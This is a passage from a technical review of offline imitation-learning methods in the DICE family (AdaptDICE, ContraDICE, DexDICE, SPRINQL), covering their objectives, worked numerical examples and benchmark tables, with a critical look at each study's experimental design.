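where $\Delta_{\mathrm{src}}$ is the gap between the source weights and the latest target weights, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is a running average of how much the target weights change from one update to the next. If those are 0.9 and 0.1, the source gets a share of 0.1. When the target weights settle down, the source's share shrinks towards zero, even if the target weights have settled on something wrong. The rule measures stability, so the theoretical bound doesn't cover it.

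The table shows average returns over five runs. The target-only column is ordinary DemoDICE. For the arm tasks, the source and target are different commercial robot arms.

| Task | Source weights only | Target weights only | AdaptDICE | AdaptDICE, five times the imperfect data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,039 | 2,534 | 2,290 | 2,381 |
| Ant | 1,048 | 3,922 | 3,673 | 5,038 |
| Half-cheetah | −2 | −2 | 4,171 | 10,106 |
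| Lifting a block | 4.3 | 11.9 | 38.5 | 68.9 |
| Opening a door | 60.1 | 58.1 | 139.5 | 181.4 |
| Wiping a table | 2.9 | 13.9 | 19.7 | 44.1 |

Transfer clearly helped on the block and door tasks, and probably on the half-cheetah, where results varied widely between runs. It had little or no benefit on the other three tasks. The half-cheetah result is odd because neither set of weights worked alone. The bound doesn't explain why combining them would work better than using either one, although averaging two noisy estimates can cancel some of their errors.

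Using five times as much imperfect data raised the average on every task. The larger dataset also contained five times as many unlabelled expert trajectories, and there was no target-only run on it, so we can't tell whether the source robot still contributed anything.

### Avoiding bad demonstrations

Users may also want to add a goal later, such as avoiding certain behaviour. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, assume a small set of bad demonstrations in addition to the good ones and the unlabelled data. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

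$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^G)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^B),$$

where $d^G$ and $d^B$ are the occupancies behind the good and bad demonstrations.

DICE derivations need a convex objective, and subtracting one convex function from another usually destroys convexity. Here it survives for $\alpha\le 1$, because the objective equals

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^U)-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\Psi],\qquad \Psi=\log\frac{d^G}{d^U}-\alpha\log\frac{d^B}{d^U}.$$

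The second term is linear in the occupancy, and the first is convex if its coefficient is nonnegative. $\Psi$ acts as a reward. Suppose a pair has density 0.5 in the good data and 0.2 in the pool. At $\alpha=0.5$, its reward is 1.26 if its density in the bad data is 0.1, and 0.57 if that density is 0.4.

The new goal changes what the learner imitates, even with perfect data. Suppose that in a single state the expert takes two actions 60% and 40% of the time, and the bad demonstrator takes them 90% and 10% of the time. At $\alpha=0.5$, the best policy is proportional to $(d^G)^2/d^B$, so it takes the first action 20% of the time and the second 80%. This is reasonable if the first action is what makes the bad demonstrator bad, but if that action is harmless, the learner has moved away from the expert without any benefit.

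At $\alpha=1$ the penalty vanishes, and Hoang and colleagues point out that the problem becomes ordinary offline reinforcement learning with the reward $\Psi$. The data's density also cancels, so $\Psi$ reduces to $\log(d^G/d^B)$. A two-stage pipeline could therefore pursue the same goal by training a classifier to separate good from bad demonstrations, relabelling the dataset with the resulting reward, and relying on the offline algorithm to guard against actions the data doesn't cover. For $\alpha$ below 1, ContraDICE needs its own derivation. Its weights contain $e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)}$, so at $\alpha=0.9$ a difference of 1 in $\Psi$ changes a weight by a factor of about 22,000.

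### A second expert for safety

Demonstrations that are both fast and safe can be difficult to collect, but it is easier to collect some that are fast and others that are safe. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from a performance expert, who does the task well but may break safety rules, and a safety expert, who follows the rules but may be slow.

One could give DemoDICE a penalty for straying from the safety expert's occupancy, but the learner would then pick up the slow habits along with the safe ones. DexDICE instead matches the performance expert's occupancy $d^P$ and restricts the learner to pairs that the safety expert might visit:

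$$\min_{d}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever }\ d^S(s,a)=0.$$

The constraint limits where the learner can go but not how often it goes there. To find the safe region, DexDICE trains a discriminator to tell safe data from unlabelled data, then sets a threshold that rejects about 1% of the safe demonstrations. Pairs above the threshold get a bonus $\lambda$ in the advantage, which multiplies their cloning weights by $e^\lambda$. At $\lambda=3$, for example, a safe pair counts about 20 times as much as an otherwise equal unsafe one. Training adjusts $\lambda$ together with the value function.

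Seo and colleagues tested a two-stage alternative that keeps an existing algorithm for safe offline reinforcement learning and changes only the labels. They used DexDICE's discriminators to label each recorded step with a reward of 0 or 1 and a cost of 0 or 1, then trained three existing methods on the labels. CDT and TraC used both the rewards and the costs, while FISOR-IL used only the costs.

The tests covered 38 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations from each expert. For each method, the table gives the number of tasks on which it kept its average cost within the limit, the number on which it had the best return among the methods that did so (tied methods are all counted), and its average normalised return over all tasks.

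| Method | Safe tasks | Best safe return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the performance expert | 5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| DemoDICE, trained on all the data | 12 | 5 | 0.56 |
| DemoDICE, with only the safe demonstrations as its data | 32 | 9 | 0.32 |
| FISOR-IL, cost labels | 4 | 4 | 0.59 |
| CDT, reward and cost labels | 20 | 8 | 0.38 |
| TraC, reward and cost labels | 29 | 9 | 0.23 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.45 |

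Relabelling produced mostly safe behaviour with TraC, but at about half of DexDICE's return. With FISOR-IL it produced almost no safe behaviour. As with ORIL and SMODICE, the same labels worked with one learner and failed with another.

The test puts relabelling at a disadvantage because reducing the scores to 0 or 1 discards information. If the reward threshold is a density ratio of 1, pairs with ratios of 1.1 and 50 both get a reward of 1. DexDICE keeps the full log ratio for performance. A fairer test would give the other learners the same log ratio as a reward and only the safety label as a cost.

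Seo and colleagues also prove that an ideal policy under the constraint will, with high probability, never enter the unsafe region. The trained policy gives every action some probability, so it falls short of that ideal. They acknowledge the gap and report that replacing proposed actions with ones inside the estimated safe region narrows it.

On a real wheeled robot that had to drive around two obstacles, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials and never came too close to an obstacle. DemoDICE, trained on all the data, reached the goal in eight trials and was too close 0.7% of the time. FISOR-IL also reached it in eight, but was too close 4.9% of the time. Ten trials are too few to distinguish ten successes from eight, but the difference between DexDICE and FISOR-IL in time spent too close to obstacles is more convincing.

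DexDICE does allow one kind of reuse. Seo and colleagues point out that if a safety rule changes, the user can collect new safe demonstrations and keep the performance demonstrations. The policy needs retraining, but the objective stays the same. A direct method can therefore let users replace some of its data even when its reward and learner are hard to separate.

### Inspecting a recovered reward

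An explicit reward should also let users check what the agent has learned. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) made such a check in *SPRINQL*, which learns from several sets of demonstrations that the user has ranked by quality. SPRINQL first trains a reference reward on the rankings. If two trajectories have total reference rewards of 3 and 1, the model gives the first an 88% chance of being the better one, and training raises the probability it gives to the correct order. SPRINQL then learns a Q-function, keeping its implied reward close to the reference while matching the policy to the demonstrations, with more weight on the better sets.

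Subtracting the discounted next value from the Q-function recovers the reward. To test this, Hoang and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a trained agent's actions on five MuJoCo tasks and compared each trajectory's recovered return with its true return. Their plots show a roughly linear relationship on every task.

This is a fairly easy test, because a reward that only detected noise might pass it. The researchers had made the lower-quality demonstrations by adding noise to an expert's actions, so the reference reward had already learned to rank behaviour by how noisy it was.

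They also trained a version without the matching term, which amounts to a two-stage pipeline that runs conservative Q-learning on the reference reward. It performed worse than full SPRINQL, and its recovered returns did not track the true ones on every task. The matching term therefore seems to improve both the policy and the reward, at least for this reference reward and this learner. A harder test would use behaviour that is bad but not noisy, such as running smoothly in the wrong direction.
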